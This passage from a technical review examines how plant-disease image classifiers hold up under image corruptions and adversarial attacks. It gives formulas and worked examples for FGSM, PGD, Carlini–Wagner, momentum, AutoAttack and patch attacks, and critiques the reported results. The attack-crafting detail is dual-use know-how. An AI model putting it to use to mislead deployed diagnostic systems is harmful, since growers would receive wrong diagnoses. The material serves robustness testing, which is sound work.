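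The laboratory scores may also be slightly too high. *AgriPath* lists 60,784 PlantVillage photographs, about 6,500 more than the original collection contains. It appears to use an enlarged version by Geetharamani and Pandian. According to *A compact deep learning approach integrating depthwise convolutions and spatial attention*, they added altered copies of photographs to the smaller classes. The test would be easier if a copy were in the training set and its original in the test set. *AgriPath* searched for duplicates and corrected the overlap it found, but acknowledges that near-duplicates may remain.

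Large vision-language models lost less performance when tested on field photographs. The best of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, still scored only 24.6 after training on laboratory photographs alone, which is far too low for use on a farm.

Clean accuracy on field photographs can be low even when the training photographs are of the same kind. Dalal and colleagues' four networks averaged 44.0% on PlantDoc, a collection of 2,569 pictures from the internet, compared with 87.5% on PlantVillage. PlantDoc is harder partly because it is much smaller and has 27 classes in their version. At 44.0% accuracy, a network misclassifies more than half the test photographs before any attack, so a tester has to report whether robust accuracy includes these photographs.

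Luo and colleagues' clean accuracies all come from PlantVillage photographs, so they don't measure performance in an orchard. They also don't show how close each decision was. A network that scored the correct class 0.1 above the runner-up on every photograph would have 100% accuracy, and so would one with leads of 10, although a much smaller change to the photograph might be enough to alter the first network's answer. The leads are easy to record, but they aren't enough to judge how easily an answer can be changed, since a network with larger weights can have larger leads and also react more strongly to each change in a pixel.

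### How a corruption test works

A tester without field photographs can at least run a corruption test, which adds blur, noise, fog and similar faults to the photographs they have and measures how accuracy changes. The standard procedure comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). *From Code to Field* (de Andrade, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) applied it to mango leaves.

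The original collection had 4,000 photographs, 500 in each of eight classes. A program applied 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity, producing 95 altered versions of the collection. The labels stayed the same, because a foggy picture of anthracnose still shows anthracnose. Five networks trained only on clean photographs then classified the images in all 95 versions, and their error rates were recorded.

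The next step reduces the 95 error rates to a single score. For each type of corruption c, the tester adds up the network's error rates E at the five severity levels and divides by the same sum for a reference network:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\,\text{ref}}_{s,c}}$$

The division keeps severe corruptions, on which every network does badly, from dominating the result. The average over all corruption types is the mean corruption error (mCE), and lower is better. The relative mCE first subtracts each network's error rate on clean photographs, so it measures only the accuracy lost to corruption.

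The two versions can give quite different results. Suppose the reference network has error rates of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% at the five levels, and the tested network has 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%. The sums are 300 and 150, so the tested network's corruption error is 50, half that of the reference. But if the reference is wrong on 30% of clean photographs and the tested network on none, each network's increases over its clean error rate add up to 150 points, so the relative figure is 100.

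### Results for mango leaves

De Andrade and colleagues used ResNet-101 as their reference. LCNN is a small network that an earlier group designed for mango leaves.

| Network | Error on clean photographs | mCE | Relative mCE | Most damaging corruption (macro-F1, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 31.9% | 100 | 100 | Shot noise (0.30) |
| ResNet-50 | 28.9% | 105.3 | 135.9 | Impulse noise (0.32) |
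| Xception | 2.1% | 94.5 | 260.7 | Impulse noise (0.07) |
| VGG-16 | 0.6% | 63.4 | 175.2 | Frost (0.28) |
| LCNN | 0.5% | 48.9 | 134.7 | Contrast (0.23) |

LCNN made the fewest errors overall, but it lost more accuracy than ResNet-101, which started with lower accuracy. LCNN's scores also varied widely with the type of image change. It kept a macro-F1 of 0.99 on pixelated pictures, but scored only 0.33 in fog and 0.23 when the contrast changed, so its good average would be little help to a grower taking pictures on a misty morning.

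The choice of corruptions can also affect the average. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) points out that some corruptions overlap, meaning that networks that resist one tend to resist the other. The mango test includes four kinds of noise and five kinds of blur, which together make up nearly half the score. However, averaging within noise, blur, weather and digital faults first, and then across the four groups, changes LCNN's score only from 48.9 to 49.6 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

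The reference network, ResNet-101, is a bigger problem because it classified only 68% of clean mango photographs correctly. The same architecture reached 100% on the four apple labels, which suggests poor training more than a limit of the architecture. The study is therefore weak evidence that small networks withstand corruption better than large ones. De Andrade and colleagues also corrupted all 4,000 photographs, including the 80% they had used for training, which probably explains why LCNN's clean accuracy is 99.5% here but 97% on the photographs held back for testing. They ran no statistical tests of the differences between networks.

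### Faint noise on tomato leaves

*A biologically structured hierarchical vision transformer-CNN framework* (Gunasekaran, Rajkumar and Kirubhadharsini, 2026) tested only one type of corruption but found a much worse failure. Its model diagnoses tomato leaves in two stages. A small vision transformer first sorts each photograph into one of four groups: bacterial, fungal, pest-associated or healthy. For the fungal and pest-associated groups, a separate convolutional network then identifies the exact disease. The paper compared this hierarchical model with two "flat" networks, which choose among all ten labels at once, on 2,180 PlantVillage test photographs.

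The corruption was Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel value. Its strength is the standard deviation σ.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at σ = 0.02 | Accuracy at σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat convolutional network | 99.3% | 92.3% | 41.0% |
| Flat vision transformer | 96.3% | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| Hierarchical model | 97.8% | 97.6% | 97.4% |

These values of σ are on the scale the networks use, after the software divides each pixel value by about 0.225. In a stored photograph, σ = 0.05 corresponds to a standard deviation of about three steps out of 255. Noise that faint would be hard to see, yet the network that was most accurate on clean photographs misdiagnosed more than half of the noisy ones, including every case of bacterial spot.

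Gunasekaran and colleagues credit the biological grouping for the hierarchical model's stability, but the flat transformer kept 94.8% without any grouping, and they did not try an arbitrary grouping for comparison. The flat convolutional network's collapse is not a general weakness of its architecture, EfficientNet-B0, because the network that separates fungal diseases in the hierarchical model has the same architecture and was still 98.4% accurate on those diseases under the same noise. Something about the flat network's training may be responsible, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that training included altered copies of the photographs. The paper also lists 58 errors for the hierarchical model, which would make its clean accuracy 97.3%, not 97.8%.

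### Why resisting corruption is not resisting attack

The hierarchical tomato model barely reacts to noise with a standard deviation of three steps, but this doesn't show that it can withstand an attacker who moves each value by at most one step. Random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker can choose changes that add up. In the earlier linear example, noise of three steps typically shifts the lead by about 0.005, while a deliberate change of one step shifts it by 0.59.

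A corruption test measures accuracy on a fixed set of perhaps 95 alterations, such as blur and fog. Robust accuracy depends on the worst alteration within the attacker's budget, which is unlikely to be in that set. Hendrycks and Dietterich state that their benchmark does not measure worst-case adversarial changes. They also found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial protection against common perturbations.

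However, failing on faint noise does imply that a network is vulnerable to attack. About 99.7% of the values in Gaussian noise lie within three standard deviations, which is about nine steps for the stronger tomato noise. An attacker with a budget of 9/255 could therefore probably mislead the flat convolutional network on more than half of the photographs just by adding random noise, without knowing anything about its weights. Dense fog or strong blur changes many pixels by much more than nine steps, so a network that fails on those may still withstand an attack with a small budget.

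## Testing with small changes to the whole image

Random noise rarely produces the changes that mislead a classifier, so a tester has to compute them. Luo and colleagues used four standard attacks to do this for their apple-leaf networks. Accuracy fell sharply on every network, although the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. The attacks differ in how many steps they take and in which quantity they increase or decrease. These differences matter because a weak attack can make a fragile classifier look safe.

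### FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, changes the image in a single step. It works on the loss J, the quantity that training reduces. For most classifiers, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The scabbed leaf described earlier, with a 56% probability of scab, has a loss of 0.58. If that probability falls to 10%, the loss rises to 2.30. FGSM moves every colour value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

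$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives how fast the loss rises as each colour value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, so a value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. For a linear classifier with two labels, FGSM raises the loss as much as any change within the budget can. For a deep network, it only approximates the change that raises the loss most, but it takes little computation because it needs a single gradient calculation per image.

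Goodfellow and colleagues also recorded how confident the misled networks were. With a budget of 0.1 on the network's own pixel scale, a convolutional network for small colour photographs mislabelled 87.15% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. A high confidence score next to a diagnosis therefore doesn't show a grower that the photograph is unaltered.

### BIM and PGD

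FGSM computes the gradient at the original photograph, but the gradient changes as the picture moves away from it. The basic iterative method (BIM), which some papers call I-FGSM, takes T smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient before each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\right)\right)$$

The Clip function moves any colour value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value, which lies within ε of the original and between black and white. Luo and colleagues give ε/T as the usual minimum size for each of the T steps. At that minimum, a colour value changes by the full ε only if every step moves it in the same direction. If seven of ten steps raise the value and three lower it, the net change is 40% of ε.

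Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes the same updates but starts from a random point within the budget, as *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) sets out:

$$x_0 = x + \delta, \qquad \delta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$$

With an L∞ budget, the projection step in projected gradient descent is the same clipping. The random start helps when the gradient at the original photograph points in a poor direction. It also lets a tester run the attack several times and count the attack on an image as successful if any run misleads the classifier.

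Suppose a pixel has a green value of 142, the budget is 2/255, and the step size is 1/255. The green value must stay between 140 and 144.

| Stage | Sign of the gradient | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | none | 142.6 | 142.6 |
| Step 1 | + | 143.6 | 143.6 |
| Step 2 | + | 144.6 | 144 |
| Step 3 | − | 143 | 143 |

The sign turns negative in step 3 because the other 150,527 values have also changed, and raising this one further would now lower the loss. If the gradient at the original photograph was positive, FGSM would have raised this value to 144 in a single step. A value that starts at 254 can rise by only 1, whatever the budget, because the maximum is 255.

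Repeated steps usually expose more serious weaknesses than one step does, so Hummel and colleagues describe PGD as the stronger reference point for white-box tests. The advantage depends on the budget, ε. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that FGSM and PGD images become more alike as ε shrinks, because the gradient changes less over a shorter distance.

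### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The attacks above fix a budget and raise the loss as far as they can. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) looks instead for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. It minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

Here δ is the change to the image, and f measures how far the correct label is still ahead. A common choice for untargeted attacks is

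$$f(x') = \max\left(z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i,\; 0\right)$$

where z_y is the score of the correct label. This falls to zero as soon as another label catches up. The constant c sets the balance between misleading the network and keeping the change small.

C&W also keeps colour values in range without clipping. It adjusts a new variable w, from which it computes the change:

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(w) + 1\right] - x$$

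Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the altered value x + δ always lies between 0 and 1.

L∞ distance measures only the largest change to any pixel value, so the distance term doesn't limit the other changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold whenever the attack succeeded. Luo and colleagues used the L∞ version of this attack and capped the changes at the same ε as in their other attacks, so the results at each ε are comparable.

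### Attacks with momentum

BIM follows the latest gradient only, and can zigzag when the sign for a pixel keeps changing. MI-FGSM adds momentum, a running total of past gradients, and moves in the direction of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\right)$$

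Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts the gradients from all steps on the same scale. With μ = 1, old gradients count as much as new ones. If the scaled gradients for one pixel are 3, 2 and −1 in some small unit, the running totals are 3, 5 and 4. The pixel therefore moves up at all three steps, while BIM would move it down at the third.

*Plant Disease Classification and Adversarial Attack Using SimAM-EfficientNet and GP-MI-FGSM* (You, Lu and Tang, 2023) presents a variant of this attack for leaf classifiers. Before each gradient calculation, it resizes the picture through an image pyramid and evens out its distribution of light and dark values. (The abstract names gamma correction, a different brightness adjustment, instead of the second operation.) The formula is the same as the one above, except that the processed picture, D(x_t), replaces x_t inside the loss.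 This is meant to find changes that still work when the picture or the network is slightly different.

### AutoAttack

All these attacks have settings that a tester can choose badly, such as the step size. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, needs no tuning. *Multi-Scale Convolutional Reconstruction Defense Against Adversarial and Real-World Corruptions in Plant Disease Recognition* lists the four as two versions of PGD that set their own step size; FAB, which searches for the nearest point where the label changes; and Square, a black-box attack that tries square-shaped changes and needs only the network's scores. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

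The two PGD versions differ in their loss. One uses −ln p, which can fail against a very confident network. Suppose a network scores scab 2.0, black rot 1.5, healthy 0 and rust −1, and someone multiplies all its scores by 40. This changes no photograph's diagnosis, so the network is no harder to mislead. But scab now leads by 20, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1. The part of the gradient that would lower scab's score becomes zero, so the attack loses its most useful information about how to change the photograph.

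The other version uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" is another word for scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For the scabbed leaf, the DLR is −0.5/2.0, or −0.25. Multiplying the scores by 40 gives −20/80, which is still −0.25. C&W also avoids the rounding problem, since its f uses scores too. The DLR needs a third-highest score, so it doesn't work on a leaf classifier whose only labels are healthy and diseased.

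### What the attacks did to apple-leaf networks

Luo and colleagues used FGSM, BIM, PGD and C&W to attack two-label and four-label versions of VGG-16, ResNet-101, Inception V3 and DenseNet-121. They raised the maximum perturbation from 0.2/255 to 4/255. Accuracy fell as the perturbation grew, and BIM, PGD and C&W, which take many steps, reduced it more than FGSM did. VGG-16 was the most robust but still lost a lot of accuracy. Results were similar for the two-label and four-label versions. They also mention similar, unpublished results on other leaf collections.

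Their accuracies look better than they are, because they altered only half of each test set. They picked 50% of the test photographs at random, attacked those and mixed them with the unaltered other half. The accuracy on the mixture is the average of clean and robust accuracy, so

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 2 \times \text{reported accuracy} - \text{clean accuracy}$$

For a network with 100% clean accuracy, a reported accuracy of 75% means that it labelled half of the attacked images correctly, and 50% means that it labelled them all incorrectly. With a two-label network, that 50% is easy to mistake for guessing.

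Luo and colleagues published the accuracies under attack as graphs without printed values, so readers can't put exact numbers into the formula. They can still use the graphs to check whether the formula applies. The unaltered half of a mixed test set contributes about 50 percentage points, so the curve for such a set should not drop noticeably below 50%. If a curve does, the graph counts only attacked images and needs no correction.

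The correction is accurate enough where it applies. The four-label VGG-16 made about two errors on 634 clean photographs, and even if both were in the unaltered half, the corrected figure would be off by only a third of a percentage point. Reading the graph is a larger source of error, because misreading it by one percentage point changes the robust accuracy by two.

Each attack covered about 317 photographs, which also limits how precisely the networks can be compared. If each network were tested on its own random half, two networks near 50% robust accuracy would have to differ by about 8 points, or 4 points on the graphs, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Luo and colleagues don't state the number or size of the steps in their attacks, so another tester could not repeat the attacks exactly.

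A 2026 abstract by Praveena reports a similar pattern for a convolutional plant disease classifier. Accuracy dropped considerably under FGSM and even more under PGD, but only moderately under simulated changes in light, blur and sensor noise. One would expect this order if deliberate changes add up while random ones cancel out. But the abstract doesn't give the dataset, perturbation budget or accuracy, so we can't tell from it how large the differences were.

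### Changes that vanish when the image is saved

An attacker could not send an image file with changes as small as the smallest budgets Luo and colleagues used, because saving a picture in 8 bits rounds off any change smaller than 0.5/255.

FGSM moves nearly every value by exactly ε, which makes the effect of rounding easy to work out:

| Budget in memory | Change in the saved file |
|---|---|
| 0.2/255 | none |
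| 0.4/255 | none |
| 0.6/255 | 1/255 |
| 1/255 | 1/255 |
| 1.4/255 | 1/255 |
| 1.6/255 | 2/255 |

At 0.6/255, rounding makes the saved attack exceed its intended budget. Attacks with many steps change different pixels by different amounts, so at 1/255 the saved file keeps changes of more than half a level and loses smaller ones.

The part of each curve below 0.5/255 therefore shows how sensitive the network is to changes in pixel values held in memory, not what someone who intercepted an upload could achieve with an ordinary file of the network's input size. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that 8-bit images discard differences this small, and that a classifier should not react to them.

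A tester can avoid the problem by saving each attacked image, loading it again and scoring the attack by the label the classifier gives the reloaded version. The budget should be a whole number of pixel levels, so that rounding can't push a change past it. If the real service receives JPEG files, the test should save JPEG files too, because compression alters the pixel values again.

### A second study with the opposite ranking

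You et al. attacked networks trained on the full 38-label PlantVillage dataset. Their GP-MI-FGSM attack took 10 steps of 0.03 with a total budget of 0.3, and misled VGG-16 on 99.2% of images. VGG-16 was the most vulnerable of their networks, although it was the most resistant in the apple-leaf study.

Li and Lu (2023), in *Plant Disease Classification and Adversarial Attack based CL-CondenseNetV2 and WT-MI-FGSM*, used the same settings and also found VGG-16 the weakest. Their attack, WT-MI-FGSM, replaces the image pyramid with a wavelet transform, which separates coarse from fine detail. The two studies share an author, so the second is not an independent confirmation. These are the shares of images that each attack misled:

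| Network | GP-MI-FGSM (You and colleagues) | WT-MI-FGSM (Li and Lu) | I-FGSM (Li and Lu) | FGSM (Li and Lu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.2% | 99.4% | 92.4% | 92.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.1% | 96.9% | 89.3% | 88.2% |
| ResNet-18 | not given | 97.2% | 89.8% | 88.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| EfficientNet | 92.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
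| CondenseNetV2 | not tested | 94.7% | 87.4% | 86.1% |

You and colleagues give conflicting figures for their own network, a modified EfficientNet. The abstract reports an error rate of 87.6% under attack. The text reports that accuracy fell by about 91%, and that the ordinary EfficientNet's figure of 92.1% was 1.5 points higher, which implies 90.6% for the modified network. Because the two figures in the text agree, 90.6% is more likely to be right, although later papers quote 87.6%. On either figure, the modified network did better than the ordinary one, by 1.5 or 4.5 points, but still failed on about nine images in ten.

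A bigger problem is that neither study states the pixel scale of its budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 is 76.5/255, so a green value of 142 could end up anywhere from 66 to 218, a change people would see. If the software scales each value to the range from 0 to 1 and then divides it by about 0.225, as is common, the budget is about 17/255. If the values run from 0 to 255, the budget is 0.3/255, and the change vanishes when the image is saved.

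Both studies describe their changes as too small for the eye to detect and smaller than usual for a momentum attack. The usual budget for these attacks is 16/255, so only the last reading fits that description. It would also explain why ten steps of I-FGSM beat a single step of FGSM by only 0.3 to 1.3 points in Li and Lu's results, since the two attacks become similar at small budgets. But it would mean that FGSM misled VGG-16 on 92% of images by changing each pixel value by less than a third of a level, which would make the model remarkably fragile. Without knowing the scale, we can't compare these success rates with those from other studies.

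### Why VGG-16 came first in one study and last in another

The choice of attack doesn't explain the reversal. In a study by You and colleagues, GP-MI-FGSM beat FGSM by 6.7 points on VGG-16, which means FGSM alone misled VGG-16 on 92.5% of images. FGSM misled their own network on at most 86.5%. In Li and Lu's table, VGG-16 is the weakest network under all four attacks, including FGSM and I-FGSM, both of which Luo and colleagues also used.

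Luo and colleagues and You and colleagues both tested VGG-16 against DenseNet-121 but ranked them in opposite orders, so the choice of other networks in the comparison doesn't explain the conflicting rankings. The method of counting doesn't explain them either. Li and Lu's success rates include images that the network already got wrong before the attack, but those errors, 1.79% for VGG-16 and 1.63% for ResNet-50, are too small to explain the 3.9-point gap between the two networks under FGSM.

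If 0.3 means 76.5/255, the budget is nineteen times the largest in the apple-leaf study. That could explain the different results, because one network can resist small changes better than another and still do worse against large ones. If 0.3 means 0.3/255, the budget is within the range that Luo and colleagues covered, so it can't explain the difference.

Differences in training may also explain the different results. Luo et al. started all four networks from ImageNet weights. You et al. describe ImageNet pre-training as a final addition to their own network, which suggests that VGG-16 and the others learned from leaf photographs alone. Training differences like these can give networks with the same architecture very different weights, and attacks exploit the weights. The number of labels also differs. Luo et al. found the same pattern with two labels as with four, but that is little evidence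 of what would happen with 38.

No published test separates these possibilities. Work outside agriculture gives no reason to expect a fixed ranking of architectures. *Testing the limits* compared four attacks on five networks, including the smaller VGG11, and found that vulnerability varied between models and that simpler networks sometimes did better than complex ones. The two VGG-16 results are therefore poor grounds for choosing an architecture. A better basis would be to train each candidate several times on the user's own leaf photographs, then attack every copy at the same series of budgets.

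### Attacks that transfer from another network

All the results above are for an attacker who can compute the target network's gradient. An attacker who can't might estimate it from the outputs, as Wu and colleagues describe for black-box attacks. The simplest way is to change one colour value at a time and measure the effect on the scores. This takes over 150,000 queries per gradient for a 224 × 224 photograph, so methods such as Square try changes to whole regions, which takes fewer queries. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the adversarial image on another network and rely on it transferring to the target.

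Goodfellow and colleagues tested how well adversarial images transfer between two networks that classify handwritten digits, one trained normally and one hardened by training on adversarial images. The normal network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images computed on it, but only 40.9% of those computed on the hardened network. The hardened network misclassified 19.6% of the images computed on the normal network, slightly more than the 17.9% for images computed on the hardened network itself. An attacker with full knowledge of a network should do at least as well as one without it, so the 17.9% figure understates the hardened network's vulnerability.

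Luo et al. claim that an attacker only needs to know which public network a classifier is built on, but they didn't test this. They computed every attack using the target classifier itself. You et al. designed GP-MI-FGSM partly to transfer better between classifiers, but the success rates they report are for white-box attacks, which also use the target classifier. How well small changes transfer from one leaf classifier to another is therefore still an open question.

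Transfer, where an attack computed on one network also fools another, would not be hard to measure. A tester trains a second network on different leaf photographs, computes the attack on it, and passes the altered images to the first network. Only photographs that both networks labelled correctly before the attack should count, or ordinary errors will look like transfer. Luo and colleagues' four networks would give twelve such pairings, counting each direction separately.

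### Checking that the attack was strong enough

A high robust accuracy can mean that the classifier is hard to mislead or that the attack was poor. Three checks that need only the attacks described here can help tell the two apart.

The tester can run PGD with more steps, such as 10, then 20, then 100. Robust accuracy should fall or stay level, and the tester should report the value at which it stops falling. If it rises, the step size or the program is probably wrong. The tester also has to report results for each attack separately. Bappi, Park and Kim, in *An encoder-based defense mechanism against adversarial attacks in plant leaf disease classification*, report that the accuracy of an undefended network, ConvNeXt V2, fell from 95% to 55% under "FGSM/PGD", a single figure for two attacks at several unstated budgets. An average of 55% could come from 85% under FGSM and 25% under PGD, or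 from 55% under both.

The tester can also raise the budget until the attack has to succeed. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every photograph into the same flat grey. The network then gives them all the same label, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of the largest class. Better-chosen changes should bring accuracy close to zero at a budget well below 0.5.

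*LeafLife* (Alam and Ahmed, 2026) reports very different results for grape leaves, but they are not evidence of robustness. Accuracy was 97.66% with no attack and 97.84% at a budget of 0.2, or 51/255. The loss fell from 0.1645 to 0.1381, whereas an attack that works raises it. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every photograph the same grey, which would limit accuracy to the share of photographs in the largest of the four classes, about 27%. Accuracy would therefore have to fall from 98% to 27% or less between budgets of 0.2 and 0.5. The paper doesn't name the attack. It lists a best number of training rounds for each budget, which suggests that Alam and Ahmed trained a new network each time and may have measured its accuracy on unaltered photographs.

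*An Ensemble Deep Learning Approach for Reliable and Scalable Lemon Leaf Disease* (2026) has more believable results, since accuracy falls from 99.62% with no attack to 84.70% at 0.1 and 45.14% at 0.2. But if the scale runs from 0 to 1, the lemon classifier kept 45% accuracy when the attack could change every colour value by up to a fifth of the full range. Adversarial training can make a network more resistant, but 45% is unusually high, and a tester should repeat the test using PGD with many more steps before relying on the result.

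The third check compares AutoAttack with ordinary PGD. AutoAttack includes an improved version of PGD and counts an image as robust only if all its component attacks fail, so it should leave the same classifier with no more accuracy than ordinary PGD does at the same perturbation limit. Bappi, Shakhakarmi and colleagues report higher accuracy under AutoAttack. Their defended classifier, which first passes each photograph through a network that reconstructs the leaf, kept 84.27% accuracy under FGSM and 69.56% under PGD, both at 8/255, but 71.12% under AutoAttack.

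A likely reason is that Bappi, Shakhakarmi and colleagues computed the attacks on the classifier alone and added the reconstruction afterwards, as their description of the process suggests. AutoAttack stops changing an image once the classifier mislabels it, so many of its images may lie only just past the point where the label changes, and a slight reconstruction could move them back. PGD usually runs all its steps and pushes images further past that point. If the attacks were computed this way, none of the three figures measures an attack on the complete system, and an attacker who computed the gradient through both networks would probably do better. The paper also averages the three figures into a "mean robust accuracy" of 74.98%. An attacker can pick the attack that works best, so even without this problem the robust accuracy would be no higher than 69.56%.

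## Testing with patches that cover part of the image

In a patch test, the attacker may change the pixels in a small region to any colours, so the tester reports robust accuracy for a given size and number of patches rather than for a perturbation budget. The usual patch for a 224 × 224 pixel leaf photograph is a 16 × 16 pixel square. One patch covers about 0.5% of the photograph, and four cover about 2%.

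A patch changes few values, but it can change each by a large amount. In the linear example used earlier, with an average weight size of 0.001, moving all 150,528 values by 1/255 shifted the lead by 0.59. One square holds 768 values. If the attacker sets each to its minimum or maximum, whichever reduces the correct label's lead, the values move by about half the full range on average, and the lead shifts by 768 × 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.38. Two squares shift it by 0.77, enough to overturn scab's lead of 0.5. An attacker who can find the squares with the largest weights can shift the lead further. Changes this large also survive rounding when the picture is saved, unlike the smallest whole-image changes.

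### Why transformers are a separate case

A vision transformer divides an image into squares, which are also called patches, and the usual attack patch is the same size as one of these squares. An attack patch that exactly covers one square can affect all the others from the first layer, through self-attention, while in a convolutional network its influence spreads outwards layer by layer. A single bad square might therefore do more damage to a transformer, but the transformer might instead rely on the other 195 squares, which are intact.

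Fu, Zhang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs in 2022. Their attack, Patch-Fool, builds on an idea from LaVAN, an older attack on convolutional networks.

### LaVAN and Patch-Fool

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, replaced a small part of the photograph with computed colours:

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \delta$$

The mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and δ holds the patch's colours. The attack adjusts δ step by step to raise the score of a chosen wrong label and lower the score of the label that currently scores highest. Karmon and colleagues attacked Inception V3 with patches covering 2% of the image, placed near a corner to avoid the main object.

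A patch computed for one photograph made the network give a wrong label in 98% of trials, but shifting the patch by a single pixel stopped it from working. To make patches that would work on new photographs, others were computed on 100 photographs at random positions. These misled the network in 78.9% of attempts when their colours stayed within the valid range, and in every attempt when the colours could go outside it. Image files cannot store colours outside that range, so a test that doesn't enforce it measures an attack that is impossible with a real image file.

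*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) attacks the transformer's attention directly. It selects the image square that received the most attention from the others in the fifth layer, then changes its pixels over 250 steps, raising both the classification loss and the attention the square receives. Changing one square reduced the accuracy of DeiT-B, a transformer with 86 million weights, to 19%, and changing four reduced it to near zero.

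They also compared a smaller transformer, DeiT-S, with the convolutional ResNet-50, while limiting how far each colour value in a single square could move:

| Largest change inside the square | Robust accuracy, DeiT-S | Robust accuracy, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| 32/255 | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| No limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |

The transformer withstood mild changes better but strong ones worse. Changing only a few pixels in each square had a similar effect, and the transformer again did better. Whether transformers are more robust therefore depends on the attack, even on one set of photographs, and a whole-image test can't replace a patch test.

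Fu and colleagues gained surprisingly little from choosing carefully where to place the squares. Without the attention term in the loss, DeiT-B's accuracy was 22.1% with squares chosen by attention and 24.8% with squares chosen at random. How they combined the two parts of the loss mattered far more. Simply adding them left accuracy at 63.5%, because the two gradients conflicted.

### How AgroPatch-AutoStrike chooses its squares

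Wu and colleagues adapted this approach to plant disease in their attack, AgroPatch-AutoStrike. They tested it on 21,397 photographs of cassava from Uganda, most of them taken by farmers in their own gardens and labelled by experts. The five labels are bacterial blight, brown streak disease, green mite damage, mosaic disease and healthy. The test set has 4,280 photographs, 61% of which show mosaic disease.

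The photographs measure 800 × 600 pixels, and Wu and colleagues cropped a random 224 × 224 piece from each instead of shrinking the whole image. Each piece covers about a tenth of the photograph and may miss the symptoms, which could help explain why accuracy on unaltered images was between 71% and 85%. Labelling every photograph "mosaic disease" would give an accuracy of 61%.

To place a patch, the attack gives each square i a score:

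$$\text{score}_i = A_i\left[1 + 8\,(1 - \sigma_i^2)\right] - 0.2\,d_i$$

A_i is the attention the square receives in the last layer. The variance σ_i² measures how much the numbers in the network's description of the square vary, and a low value counts in the square's favour. The distance d_i compares the square's colour and texture with those of squares on which earlier attacks had succeeded. To find these, Wu and colleagues tried an attack on every square of 1,000 training photographs. Successful squares were mostly 85–100% green, while squares in general were mostly 30–85% green, so the attack tends to select plain leaf over edges, soil and stalks.

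The variance term has little effect on how the squares are ranked. Wu and colleagues report that σ² usually lies between 0 and 0.05, so the expression in square brackets lies between 8.6 and 9. The variance term can therefore reorder two squares only if their attention scores are within about 5% of each other.

The attack also uses its own loss, which for one photograph is

$$L = -\alpha \left(\frac{1 - p}{1 + p}\right)^{\gamma} \ln p$$

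Here p is the probability of the correct label after the attack so far, and α is larger for rare classes. Wu and colleagues set γ to 1 and wanted the loss to give more weight to images that are hard to mislead. But the fraction gives those images less weight. It is 0.05 when p is still 0.9 and 0.82 when p has fallen to 0.1.

This loss probably makes little difference compared with the ordinary −ln p. Each photograph gets its own patch, and for a single photograph both losses rise whenever p falls, so their gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. Common update rules largely cancel out that difference. The measured gain on ViT-B, the largest transformer tested, was between 0 and 3 percentage points. But Wu and colleagues report accuracies of 83% at γ = 0.5 and 82% at γ = 2, compared with 66–69% at 0, 1 and 5. Clean accuracy was 85%, so the attack almost failed at γ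 = 0.5 and 2. Nothing in the formula explains why, so something may have gone wrong in those runs.

### Results for one to four patches

These are the robust accuracies with the patches placed by the scoring method, and with four patches placed at random:

| Network | Clean accuracy | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | 4 patches, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 73.5% | 28.9% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
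| DeepViT | 70.6% | 42.8% | 24.8% | 13.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Simple-ViT | 75.0% | 47.9% | 26.6% | 14.0% | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| DeiT | 71.1% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 34.2% | 25.0% | 28.9% |
| ViT-B | 85.1% | 68.0% | 56.1% | 46.3% | 38.8% | 41.4% |

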